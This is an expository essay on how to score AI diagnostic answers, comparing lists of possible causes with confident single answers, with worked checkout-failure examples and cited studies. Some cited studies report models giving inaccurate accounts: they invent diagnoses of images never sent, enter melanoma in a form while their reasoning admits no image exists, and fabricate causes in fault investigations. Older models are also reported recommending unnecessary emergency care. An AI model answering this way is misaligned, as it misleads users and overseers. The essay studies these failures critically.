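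Model A's list includes the true cause 80% of the time, so Model A has a higher hit-in-list score than Model B. But Model A gives the same list whatever the cause, so an engineer who knows this learns nothing from the list about a particular incident.

Mutual information captures this difference. It is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the cause:

mutual information = entropy before the answer − average entropy after the answer

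Before either model answers, the entropy of the cause is 2.32 bits. Model A gives every incident the same answer, so each cause still accounts for 20% of the incidents with that answer. The entropy doesn't change, and the mutual information between answer and cause is zero.

Model B names each cause 20 times, correctly in 12 incidents and wrongly in two from each of the other four causes. Once it has named the certificate, for example, the certificate has a probability of 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 and each other cause has 0.10. The remaining entropy is

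−(0.60 × log₂ 0.60 + 4 × 0.10 × log₂ 0.10) = 0.44 + 1.33 = 1.77 bits

so the mutual information is 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits.

A model that always names four of the five causes conveys the 0.32 bits given earlier only if it never leaves out the true cause. Model A conveys zero bits because it always leaves out the payment provider, which is at fault in 20 of the 100 incidents, as often as a randomly chosen cause would be. Varying the list is not enough, because a model that left out a random cause each time would also convey nothing.

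Real models are less rigid than Model A, but they showed a milder form of the same fault on the psychiatric cases in *MentalBench*. Their lists changed far too little when the deciding fact was present.

### When the cases really look alike

A model is sometimes right to repeat a list. If the only information in all 100 tickets is that customers cannot pay, the model cannot tell the tickets apart and should give them all the same answer. With the checkout's original probabilities, the right list for a reader with B = 9C would be the release, the database, the certificate and the network every time.

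This is a good defence of the list, but it doesn't make the list informative. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, an answer cannot contain more information about the cause than the evidence it is based on. If the tickets are identical, no answer based on them can distinguish the incidents, and a single name would be just as uninformative as a list. Model B's record would then be impossible, so if Model B achieved it from the same tickets, they must have differed in some way that Model A failed to use. An evaluator can check for such a difference by giving the tickets to an experienced engineer or another model and seeing whether either does better than chance.

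Sometimes the cases differ in ways the model's input doesn't show. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) analyzes prediction sets, which are lists adjusted to include the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It proves that, on average, a degraded version of the evidence shortens these lists by no more than the original does, apart from errors caused by limited data and imperfect probabilities.

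Lee, Park and colleagues found such degraded evidence in a test on a bank's computer systems (*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, 2026). A standard program picked out measurements that looked abnormal and passed them to a language model. The faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents, but had the most abnormal measurement in only 8%. The program flagged one memory measurement in 97% of the periods when nothing was wrong, because routine clean-up made memory use rise and fall. Comparing that measurement with the whole fault-free record, instead of the preceding five minutes, cut the false alarms to 4%.

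The incidents were therefore much easier to tell apart in the original data than in the model's input. Lee and colleagues annotated each metric and log signal with how often it looks abnormal in normal operation. With these annotations and further training, a small model diagnosed 48.7% of the bank's incidents fully correctly, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system. The training probably accounts for part of that gain.

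How much a reader learns from a repeated list also depends on what they already know. A new engineer who has never thought about certificates learns from the first list that certificates can expire, but learns nothing more from the next 99.

### Totals over many cases

A shop may want to know how many failures each cause produced in a year. Suppose 100 failures occurred in proportion to the original probabilities, and a model named the true cause every time but added one or three false causes at random. An evaluator could give each listed cause one point, or split one point equally among the causes on each list.

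| Cause | True number | Two names, credit split | Four names, all counted | Four names, credit split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 40 | 27.5 | 85.0 | 21.3 |
| Database overload | 25 | 21.9 | 81.3 | 20.3 |
| Expired certificate | 15 | 18.1 | 78.8 | 19.7 |
| Network fault | 12 | 17.0 | 78.0 | 19.5 |
| Payment provider outage | 8 | 15.5 | 77.0 | 19.3 |

The release caused five times as many failures as the payment provider. But when each list has four names, the release gets only about 10% more credit than the payment provider, whichever way the evaluator counts.

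A formula in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) explains the flattening:

counted share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

When the model lists four causes, it names a given cause every time that cause is at fault (a true-positive rate of 1) and 75% of the time when it isn't (a false-positive rate of 0.75). The gap between these rates is 0.25, so every difference between causes shrinks to a quarter of its true size, and the release's lead over the payment provider falls from 32 to 8. Splitting the credit four ways reduces that lead to 2.

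An evaluator who knows both rates can reverse the formula. For the release, (0.85 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) gives the correct share, 0.40. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.73 instead of 0.75, the payment provider's share comes out at 0.15, almost twice its true value. For Model A's fixed list, the two rates are equal, so the correction would require dividing by zero.

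Models that answer differently can also have the same totals. In the example with 20 incidents from each cause, Model B names each cause 20 times, as a perfect model would, even though 40 of its answers are wrong.

The same thing happens in mortality statistics based on verbal autopsy, which infers causes of death from interviews with relatives. Researchers have started to use language models for this, and in *LAVA*, Chen and McCormick (2025) found that GPT-5 identified the cause correctly for 48.6% of adults. In *Measuring causes of death in populations*, Flaxman, Serina and colleagues (2015) showed that a total can be nearly right even when most of the individual diagnoses are wrong. They assigned causes to 2,702 deaths at random, in proportion to a known mix of causes. This attributed 262 deaths to stroke, close to the true number of 266, but correctly identified only 28 of those 266.

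Splitting credit can also inflate vague causes. French death certificates from 2010 listed 3.4 causes on average. In *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (2016), Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues compared two ways of counting these deaths. The usual method assigns each death to one underlying cause, while the alternative splits it equally among all the listed causes. Under the equal split, the death rate for cancers and other tumours was 36% lower, and the rate for symptoms and ill-defined causes was 253% higher. Ill-defined causes overtook tumours, at about 206 deaths per 100,000 people compared with 184.

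An equal split is easier to defend for death certificates than for a model's list of rival causes, because several conditions may have contributed to the same death. But a vague entry such as "a configuration problem" could gain credit in the same way if a model added it to most of its lists.

Counting only one cause per case avoids these problems, but then the total depends on how the evaluator chooses that cause. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had a language model look for several types of reasoning error in 1,546 failed answers to maths problems. The model found evidence of more than one type in 50.1% of the failures. A program then assigned each failure to the first type that matched. One type's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending only on the order in which the program checked the types.

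Adding up calibrated probabilities is a better solution, because the sum for each cause equals the number of failures it is expected to have caused, however many causes each answer names. *Moving from Data on Deaths to Public Health Policy in Agincourt* added up likelihoods in this way for 6,153 deaths in South Africa. The ten leading causes made up 88.2% of the total, compared with 83.3% when physicians chose the causes, so the method had not flattened the differences between causes. The physicians' totals are not a perfect reference, but eight of the ten leading causes were the same.

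### What the reader has to check

A longer list gives an engineer more causes to check. If she checks the five checkout causes in order of probability and stops when she finds the fault, she needs 2.2 checks on average, compared with three in random order.

Causes lower on a ranked list are usually correct less often. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes a system that ranks the possible causes of failures in mobile apps. The true cause was first in 50% of cases, among the top three in 71% and among the top five in 88%. The second and third causes therefore added 21 percentage points between them, and the fourth and fifth added 17.

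If a model is reliable enough, the engineer can also act on a single named cause without checking it, for example by restoring the previous release. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out an error rate below which checking an AI's output is not worth the time. With an unranked list of four rival causes, she always has to check, because at least three of them are wrong.

The loss that Zhang and Bates use suits a reader who checks every name on the list. It is the length of the list plus a fixed penalty if the true cause is missing. Model A's average loss is then four checks plus 20% of the penalty, and Model B's is one check plus 40% of the penalty. The engineer could also ignore both models and check all five causes, for a loss of five checks. Model B has a lower loss than that if the penalty is less than 10 checks, and checking everything has a lower loss if the penalty is more. Model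 A is never the best choice, because it beats Model B only when the penalty is more than 15 checks, and checking all five causes then beats both models.

People also seem to benefit from lists whose length varies with the case. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people did classification tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Some had no list, some had lists of a fixed length, and others had lists that were longer when the classifier was less certain. Both kinds of list included the correct answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable ones in all three tasks. Those lists were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how hard the case was, so either feature could explain the benefit. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that theory doesn't fully settle how someone should act on such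 a list, whereas calibrated probabilities can be used directly in a decision.

The best evidence on lists of causes comes from a small study of software failures in Volvo's self-driving mining trucks. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had a group of language-model agents diagnose 12 past failures and give three ranked hypotheses for each. Two engineers who knew the eventual fix rated the hypotheses without seeing their ranks, and accepted a hypothesis if it would have led to a fix in the right place.

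One engineer accepted a hypothesis in nine cases. In those cases, the first acceptable hypothesis had an average rank of 1.22, better than the 1.67 expected from a random order. The other, stricter engineer accepted a hypothesis in only four cases, and the average rank was 1.75, no better than random.

Someone who worked down each list and stopped at the first acceptable hypothesis would need 20 checks to solve nine cases by the first engineer's ratings, or about two checks per solved case. By the second engineer's ratings, the same lists would take 31 checks to solve four cases, or about eight per solved case. The system's own scores would not have shown which lists were worth checking, since their correlation with the engineers' ratings across all 36 hypotheses was only 0.02.

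Seegers and colleagues also asked for ratings of clutter in the timeline of events that accompanied each diagnosis, but not in the list of hypotheses. On a scale from 1 (almost only irrelevant events) to 5 (almost none), both engineers gave a median of 3. Two language models used as judges gave a median of 4, and their agreement with the engineers was at about chance level or below. If model judges rate irrelevant causes as leniently, an evaluator who relies on them will underestimate how much a long list burdens its reader.

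## Confident but wrong answers

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by confidently naming one cause when the evidence leaves several open. If that cause is wrong, the answer is a confident error. The same model can make both mistakes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the psychiatric cases in *MentalBench*. A single answer can also combine them. "The cause is the database, the certificate or the network" is a list hedge, but if the release was at fault, the answer is also wrong and shows no sign of doubt.

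### Wrong answers that carry no hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models signal doubt when they are wrong. It tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model can respond to the incomplete version by asking what the user means or by guessing.

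The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions.

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share without any sign of doubt is probably a little lower, because Sadi and colleagues grouped words like "likely" with plain statements. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference is too small to help a reader much. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would check about 200 of the 1,169 answers and miss about 390 of the 518 errors.

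Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

These were general knowledge questions, so the 75.3% can't be applied to diagnosis. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and set them to reason as little as possible or not at all. Models seem to express more doubt on medical questions. In *Green Shielding*, most of each model's answers to patients' own questions expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis. The weak link between hedging and error probably does apply to diagnosis, since a model that hedges nearly every diagnosis gives its reader no better warning than one that never hedges.

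### Diagnoses of a missing image

A medical system can lose an image before it reaches the model, for instance when a file fails to load. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) imitated this by asking Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole without sending any image. The prompt listed one attached image, and most prompts also gave the user's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form, but they could leave the diagnosis blank.

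Language models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in about half of its responses and accounted for roughly nine-tenths of all invented diagnoses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented one. Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to diagnose, but it diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man asking about a skin mole. It also diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 43 of 100 responses to a 32-year-old Black man asking about a chest X-ray. One of those sarcoidosis diagnoses included the explanation "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern".

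Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have been using accurate base rates. But a higher-than-average base rate can still be very low. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 moles become melanoma. A cause with a probability of 0.0001 passes the inclusion threshold only if the benefit of naming it when it is true is at least about 10,000 times the harm of naming it when it is false. Moles that people choose to photograph are surely riskier than average, but nothing in the prompt could justify naming melanoma as the diagnosis almost every time.

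Changing one word in the prompt affected Claude but had little effect on GPT-5.4. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times, so an evaluator who had tried only "skin lesion" would have concluded that Claude was safe. For a 65-year-old woman who called herself brown, GPT-5.4's most common answer was seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the change in wording raised its share of answers only from 62% to 65%.

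In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image, but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning would probably treat the answer as a refusal, while a program that reads only the diagnosis field would miss the hedge and record melanoma. GPT-5.4 gave no such warning in any of its 77 sarcoidosis diagnoses for the young Black man.

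### Unsupported detail in diagnoses of cloud faults

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines how diagnostic systems built on language models go wrong. In one test it describes, on an online shop, a disk fault on a storage server slowed the services that depended on it. The system named the advertising service, which was always producing alarms, as the cause and never checked the storage servers.

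The researchers collected 5,000 investigations of simulated faults and examined 154 failed ones by hand. All 154 came from ThinkDepth.ai, a general research system, running on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-plus. Each model had investigated the same 500 faults.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right service | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Failed investigations | 50 | 104 |
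| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% of failures | 34.6% of failures |
| Fabricated a cause | 82.0% of failures | 20.2% of failures |
| Misread what the data meant | 86.0% of failures | 61.5% of failures |

Sonnet's 82% amounts to only 41 of 500 investigations, or 8%, compared with 21, or 4%, for Qwen. Lu and colleagues counted a cause as fabricated if it fell outside a prescribed set of possible states, so some of these answers may have been closer to the truth than "fabricated" implies. The figures also exclude any fabrication in investigations that named the right service.

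A model can keep an early hypothesis without ending its investigation early. Failed investigations took more rounds of queries on average than successful ones (38 versus 31 for Sonnet, and 51 versus 43 for Qwen). Some of the models therefore gathered plenty of evidence and still kept an explanation that it contradicted.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent these reasoning faults by giving the models a summary of the available data at the start, along with instructions to audit the investigation and check the conclusion against the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of system, model and test set. But the models misread the data no less often, so a reminder to check the evidence seems to help less when a model misunderstands what it finds.

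Riddell and colleagues had earlier sorted the reasoning failures of six older models into 16 types. One of them, unjustified instance specificity, is close to the reverse of a list hedge. Large online services usually run several identical copies of each program, and a model makes this error when it blames one copy without evidence that distinguishes it from the others. Suppose the checkout's new release runs on four servers. If the release has a 0.40 probability of being the cause and each server is equally likely to be the source, "the release on server 3" has a probability of only 0.10, even though the added detail makes the answer sound better informed.

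Other failures include reporting alerts that are not in the data, settling on one hypothesis too soon, and failing to revise a claim after contrary evidence. GPT-5 labelled 3,073 investigations for these failures. Correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common when it found that the model had settled on one hypothesis too soon. This is a correlation, and difficult faults could cause both the early choice and the wrong answer.

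The same experiment shows how requiring a list can produce confident errors. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses for every fault, and noticed that models often had to "reach" for the second and third. Weak evidence was associated with more correct answers, because the scoring gave credit if any of the three hypotheses was right and flagged a failure if any was badly supported. A model could find the true cause, add two guesses, and give each guess a component, a fault type and a justification.

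### What an 80% failure rate measures

The best-known evidence that models commit too early comes from medicine. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models went through each case in stages, from differential diagnosis to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage they had to select every correct option, and medical students compared their answers with the manual's.

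Rao and colleagues found that models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but did much better on final diagnosis. They conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty, while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced the study in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, which reports that all the models failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

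But this study counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A model failed if it found only four of five conditions, and also if it found all five and added a sixth. The checkout example can show how this rule obscures the difference between the two errors. Suppose a question offers the five causes as options, and the reference answer is the release, the database and the certificate.

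| Answer | Result | Options judged correctly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Fail | 3 of 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Release, database | Fail | 4 of 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Release, database, certificate | Pass | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five causes | Fail | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first answer commits too early and the last one includes too many options, but both fail. They also score the same, three out of five, when each correctly judged option earns partial credit. Only recall and precision show that their errors are opposite.

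Partial credit makes the models' performance look less bad. In a regression by Rao and colleagues, accuracy was 0.21 lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, for which Mass General Brigham reports accuracy above 90%. That puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at roughly 75%, which is possible only if partly correct answers earned some credit. This accuracy is easily compatible with a high failure rate when an answer must be entirely correct to pass. If a question had six options and a model judged each one correctly with an independent probability of 0.75, it would get all six right only 18% of the time and fail 82% of such questions.

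For the same reason, the gap between the failure rates for differential and final diagnosis is hard to interpret. A question with several correct options offers more ways to fail than a question with one. The 0.21 gap in accuracy suggests that differential diagnosis was harder even with partial credit, but the models also had much less information at that stage.

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used 36 cases from the same manual. Their scoring, which uses recall as the measure of accuracy, can partly test the explanation. ChatGPT-4o, which Rao and colleagues also tested, had a recall of 71.1% for differential diagnosis on the cases set aside for comparing prompts.

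This is hard to reconcile with a model settling on single answers. A model that names one condition can have a recall of at most 50% when two are correct, and at most 20% when five are, as in the example Chai and Zomorrodi use to explain their scoring. Unless many of the questions had only one correct option, ChatGPT-4o must often have selected several. It still missed more than a quarter of the correct options, so omission is a problem, but a milder one than Rao and colleagues describe.

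A model that selected every option would score 100% on recall, so recall can't reveal over-selection. Precision can, but Chai and Zomorrodi put it in a supplement and base their conclusions on recall. Their conclusions therefore don't account for how many wrong conditions the models added. Recall alone also doesn't show why ChatGPT-4o's score fell to 56.0% when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model may have selected fewer conditions, or it may have selected the wrong ones.

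The models' final diagnoses were right more than 90% of the time, which is another reason for doubt. If the models had settled on one wrong disease at the start, they should often have repeated it at the end. They may have started with the right disease or changed their answers when test results arrived, and neither would be a harmful early commitment. The experiment by Feng and colleagues, which revealed evidence one item at a time and made the first answer final, is much better evidence that some models commit too soon.

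### The case for a list

If a model is going to be wrong, it may seem obvious that a list hedge does less harm than a confident error. The argument has three premises:

1. A list contains the true cause more often than a single name does.
2. The reader can check the causes on the list and recognise the true one.
3. Checking costs less than acting on a wrong cause.

The first premise holds for any list that includes the cause the model would otherwise have named alone, because adding names can't remove the true cause. For the checkout, the release has a 0.40 probability of being the true cause, while a list of the release, the database, the certificate and the network has a 0.92 probability of including it. The second premise requires a test that settles each case, such as looking up the certificate's expiry date.

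The third depends on how large the two losses are. Suppose each check takes five minutes, and exactly one of the five causes is at work. An engineer with the four-cause list checks the causes in order and stops when she finds the fault. If she finds no fault in any of the four, the payment provider must be the cause. On average she needs 2.15 checks, or about 11 minutes.

Another engineer reads "The new release broke the checkout" and immediately restores the previous version. The probability that this is a mistake is 0.60, and if it is, she loses some time before she realises it. She then checks the remaining causes in order of probability, which adds 1.15 checks on average, counting the cases where she needs none.

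| Time lost by acting on a wrong cause | Average delay with the confident answer | Average delay with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2 hours | 78 minutes | 11 minutes |

The list wins once a wrong repair costs more than about eight minutes. In general, if the leading cause has probability p, checking it before acting is worthwhile when

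(1 − p) × cost of acting on a wrong cause > cost of the check

If a model's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, checking it before acting is worthwhile when a wrong action would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as the check. At 95%, a wrong action would have to be more than 20 times as bad, so a model that is nearly always right can often do without a list of other possible diagnoses.

The example shows why the rule doesn't mention the list's length. Suppose the engineer who was given only one cause had checked the release before restoring the old version. If she knew the other four causes and checked them in random order, she would need 2.35 checks on average, or about 12 minutes. The list would have saved her one minute. Nearly all of the list's advantage over the confident answer came from its reader checking before acting.

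A confident error therefore does most of its harm by leading the reader to skip the check. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which users relied on the confidence a model expressed. If so, "Probably the release, but check it first" would prevent much of the harm while naming only one cause. A list of possible causes helps more when the reader doesn't already know what else could be wrong, which is much more likely for a patient than for an engineer who runs the shop's systems.

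### Where the argument fails

Models' lists of possible causes often omit the true one. Riddell and colleagues tested models on two cloud systems. On the easier one, Qwen 3 32B named the faulty component first in 36% of cases and somewhere in its three hypotheses in 52%. On the harder one, Qwen 3 4B had the best three-hypothesis result, with 11% for the first name and 33% for all three. In both, the two extra names included the faulty component in only about a quarter of the cases where the first name was wrong. In the rest, a reader who checked every name would have done three checks instead of one and still not found the fault, so for that reader the list was worse than a single wrong name.

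Readers may also act on only the first item in a list. An engineer who sees "the release, the database, the certificate or the network" and restores the old version at once gets no benefit from the other three causes. If half of all readers did this, the average benefit of the list would fall by half. Automated systems are especially likely to drop everything after the first item. In Vohra's results, for example, a program that took only the diagnosis field would have lost Claude's warning about the missing image. To test this directly, researchers could give some readers a list and others only its first cause, then record what they checked and did.

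Some checks, such as biopsies, can themselves do harm, and some patients get treatment on suspicion alone. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, a study of the now very old GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, found both models too cautious in emergency care. The models recommended whether to admit patients to hospital, order an X-ray or other scan, or prescribe antibiotics. GPT-3.5-turbo identified most patients who needed this care but also recommended it for many who did not. On a realistic mix of patients, its accuracy was 24% lower than a resident physician's, and GPT-4-turbo's was 8% lower. The study tested recommendations rather than diagnoses, but a long list of diagnoses can lead to the same unnecessary care if a doctor follows up every item.

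Both the number of false alarms and the harm each one does matter. Claude Opus 4.8 raised roughly 20 additional false alarms for each extra emergency patient it caught. That tradeoff could be good if each alarm led to a quick blood test, and terrible if each led to surgery.

A list can also hide ignorance. A model that names the same four causes after every failure would include the true cause 92% of the time, so the engineer could use its list for months without noticing that it never depended on the evidence. If the model always named the release as the cause, she would stop trusting it after a few checks that found nothing.

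### Which answer does less harm

Confidently naming one cause is better when the repair is quick and easy to reverse. If restoring the old release takes two minutes and does no damage, the engineer should try it, even though the new release probably isn't the cause. The repair then works as a test. She would need to know the other possible causes only if it failed, and by then she would have new evidence.

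A list of possible diagnoses is better than a single answer when a wrong action could do serious harm and a safe test can tell the candidates apart. A stroke can come from a blocked artery or from bleeding in the brain. A clot-dissolving drug can help if the artery is blocked but can kill a patient who is bleeding, and a brain scan usually distinguishes the two within minutes. A model that names both causes and recommends the scan is far safer than one that confidently names only the more common cause, even if that cause is right most of the time.

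When both the tests and the wrong treatment are dangerous, neither listing every possible condition nor naming only the most likely one is a safe rule, so the model has to apply the inclusion threshold to each condition separately. A patient who would need surgery to investigate a 2% possibility may be better off waiting for more evidence.

When the evidence is missing altogether, a confident diagnosis and a long list of possibilities are both poor answers. If someone asks about a mole but forgets to attach the photograph, the model should ask for it. A list of six skin conditions would be hardly more useful than a diagnosis of melanoma.

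## How scoring rules rank a list against a wrong answer

Whether a list of possible causes does less harm than a confident wrong diagnosis depends on what the reader does next. A benchmark has no reader who will act on the answer, so its designers have to decide in advance how to score each kind of answer. The same list can earn full marks under one rule and zero under another, which is also the score for a wrong diagnosis.

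### Four answers to one failure

Suppose the checkout failed because the certificate had expired. One model names the certificate. Another lists the release, the database, the certificate and the network. A third blames the release alone, and a fourth declines to name a cause. Besides hit-in-list scores and F1, an evaluator could use any of these rules:

- Exact match gives one point if the answer names the causes in the reference answer and no others, and otherwise nothing. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) graded multiple-choice questions this way.
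- Precision at full recall gives nothing if the answer misses any true cause. If it misses none, the score is its precision.
- The rule that Chen and colleagues use for FrontierMat gives one point for an exact match, half a point for a correct but incomplete answer, and nothing for an answer with any wrong option.
- Utility-discounted accuracy gives part of a point to a list that includes the true cause, and less to a longer list. In the version known as u65, a correct list of *n* causes earns 1.6 ÷ *n* − 0.6 ÷ *n*², which is 0.65 for two causes.
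- A penalty for errors gives one point for the true cause and subtracts a fixed amount for each false one, here 0.25.

| Scoring rule | Right cause alone | Four-cause list | One wrong cause | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-in-list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision at full recall | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| FrontierMat's rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
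| u65 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 0.25 per false cause | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Exact match and FrontierMat's rule both give zero to the list and to the confident wrong answer. F1, precision at full recall and u65 all score the list higher than the wrong answer, but far lower than an answer that names only the right cause.

Most of the rules also score an abstention no higher than a confident error. But an abstention earns 0.30 under u65, because *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a list of every possible cause, since neither rules anything out.

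If each false cause carries a penalty, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.25, the list beats the single wrong answer by half a point. At 0.50, they tie, because the list earns 1 − 3 × 0.50 = −0.50 and the wrong answer also scores −0.50. At 1.00, the list scores −2 and the wrong answer −1. An evaluator who sets a high penalty to discourage long lists can therefore easily end up ranking a wrong answer above a list that contains the true cause.

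Two of the rules treat omissions and unsupported additions in nearly opposite ways when a failure has more than one cause. Suppose the release and the database overload together brought down the checkout. The answer "the release" earns half a point under FrontierMat's rule but nothing for precision at full recall. Answering "the release, the database and the certificate", which adds a wrong cause, scores 0.67 for precision at full recall and zero under FrontierMat's rule. A benchmark's ranking of models therefore depends partly on which error its designers chose to penalise less. FrontierMat's rule favours GPT-6-Astra, which more often left out correct statements, over models that more often added unsupported ones.

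### What each rule rewards

A model has to answer without knowing the true cause, so what matters for its behaviour is the score it can expect. For any rule that depends only on whether the list includes the true cause and how long it is, the expected score is

probability that the list includes the true cause × score for a correct list of that length

Mortier and colleagues use this to simplify the search for the best answer. Among lists of the same length, the one made up of the most probable causes is always best, because the second factor is the same for all of them. Five causes can form 31 lists, but only five need comparing: the release alone, then the release and the database, and so on. The penalty rule leads to the same five, since more probable causes are less likely to be penalized.

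| Scoring rule | 1 cause | 2 causes | 3 causes | 4 causes | 5 causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-in-list | 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Exact match, FrontierMat's rule | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.333 |
| Precision at full recall | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| u65 | 0.400 | 0.423 | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.296 |
| Penalty of 0.25 per false cause | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0 |

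A hit-in-list score never falls as the list grows, so the best strategy is to name every possible cause. Under exact match and FrontierMat's rule, when there is known to be only one true cause, adding a second name guarantees a zero. The best strategy is then to name only the release, even though that answer will be wrong six times out of ten.

Precision at full recall also rewards a single guess here, though it gives a longer list some credit. With one true cause, the expected score is the average probability of the causes named, so adding a less probable cause lowers it. For this reason, Mortier and colleagues consider precision unsuitable for judging lists. In their example, ten of a hundred possible answers each have a probability of 0.1. A list of all ten is certain to include the true answer, but its expected precision is 0.1, the same as for any one of them alone.

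These incentives change when several causes act at once. Suppose the release and exactly one other cause are certain to have been at work, and the other four keep their relative probabilities. The probability that the second cause is the database is then 0.25 ÷ 0.60 = 0.42, and the probability that it is the certificate is 0.25. Under precision at full recall, naming the release and the database has an expected score of 0.42. Adding the certificate raises it to two-thirds of 0.67, or 0.44, so the model should name three causes even though only two were at work. Under FrontierMat's rule, naming only the release is certain to score 0.50, and adding the database lowers the expected score to 0.42, so the model should leave out the second cause even though there certainly is one.

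F1 is the most familiar compromise, and for the checkout it favours naming both the release and the database. In general, adding a second cause improves the expected F1 score if that cause is more than half as probable as the first. This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't account for how much work a false lead causes, so F1 would favour the same two names whether checking the database took a minute or a week.

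F1 also rewards long lists most when the evidence is weakest. If all five causes have a probability of 0.20, naming one gives an expected F1 of 0.20, naming all five gives 0.33, and abstaining gives 0. The full list would then score highest, even though it tells the engineer only what she already knew.

The two hypothetical models show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Each diagnosed 100 failures, 20 from each of five causes. Model A always gave the same four-cause list, which included the true cause 80 times. Model B always named one cause and was right 60 times.

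| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit-in-list | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Exact match, FrontierMat's rule | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Precision at full recall | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| u65 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 0.25 per false cause | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the hit-in-list score ranks Model A first, although Model A's list never depended on the evidence. With a penalty of 0.25, Model A scores exactly zero, the same as if it had named no causes. This is because each cause occurs in 20% of these failures, and at that probability the expected gain from naming a cause equals the expected penalty.

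### How much a correct list should earn

The simplest way to give partial credit is to divide one point by the length of the list. Evaluators call this discounted accuracy, and for a single true cause it is the same as precision at full recall. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates its weakness with two doctors, one who guesses between two equally likely conditions and one who always names both. Both have an expected discounted accuracy of 1/2 per visit, even though the guesser's score is either 0 or 1 each time and the other doctor's is always 0.5.

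Someone who dislikes that variation would prefer the doctor who names both. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derived a measure with an objective part and a part that reflects how averse the decision-maker is to variable predictions. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* follows this approach and assumes that a correct list of two is worth between 0.65, the value used in u65, and 0.80.

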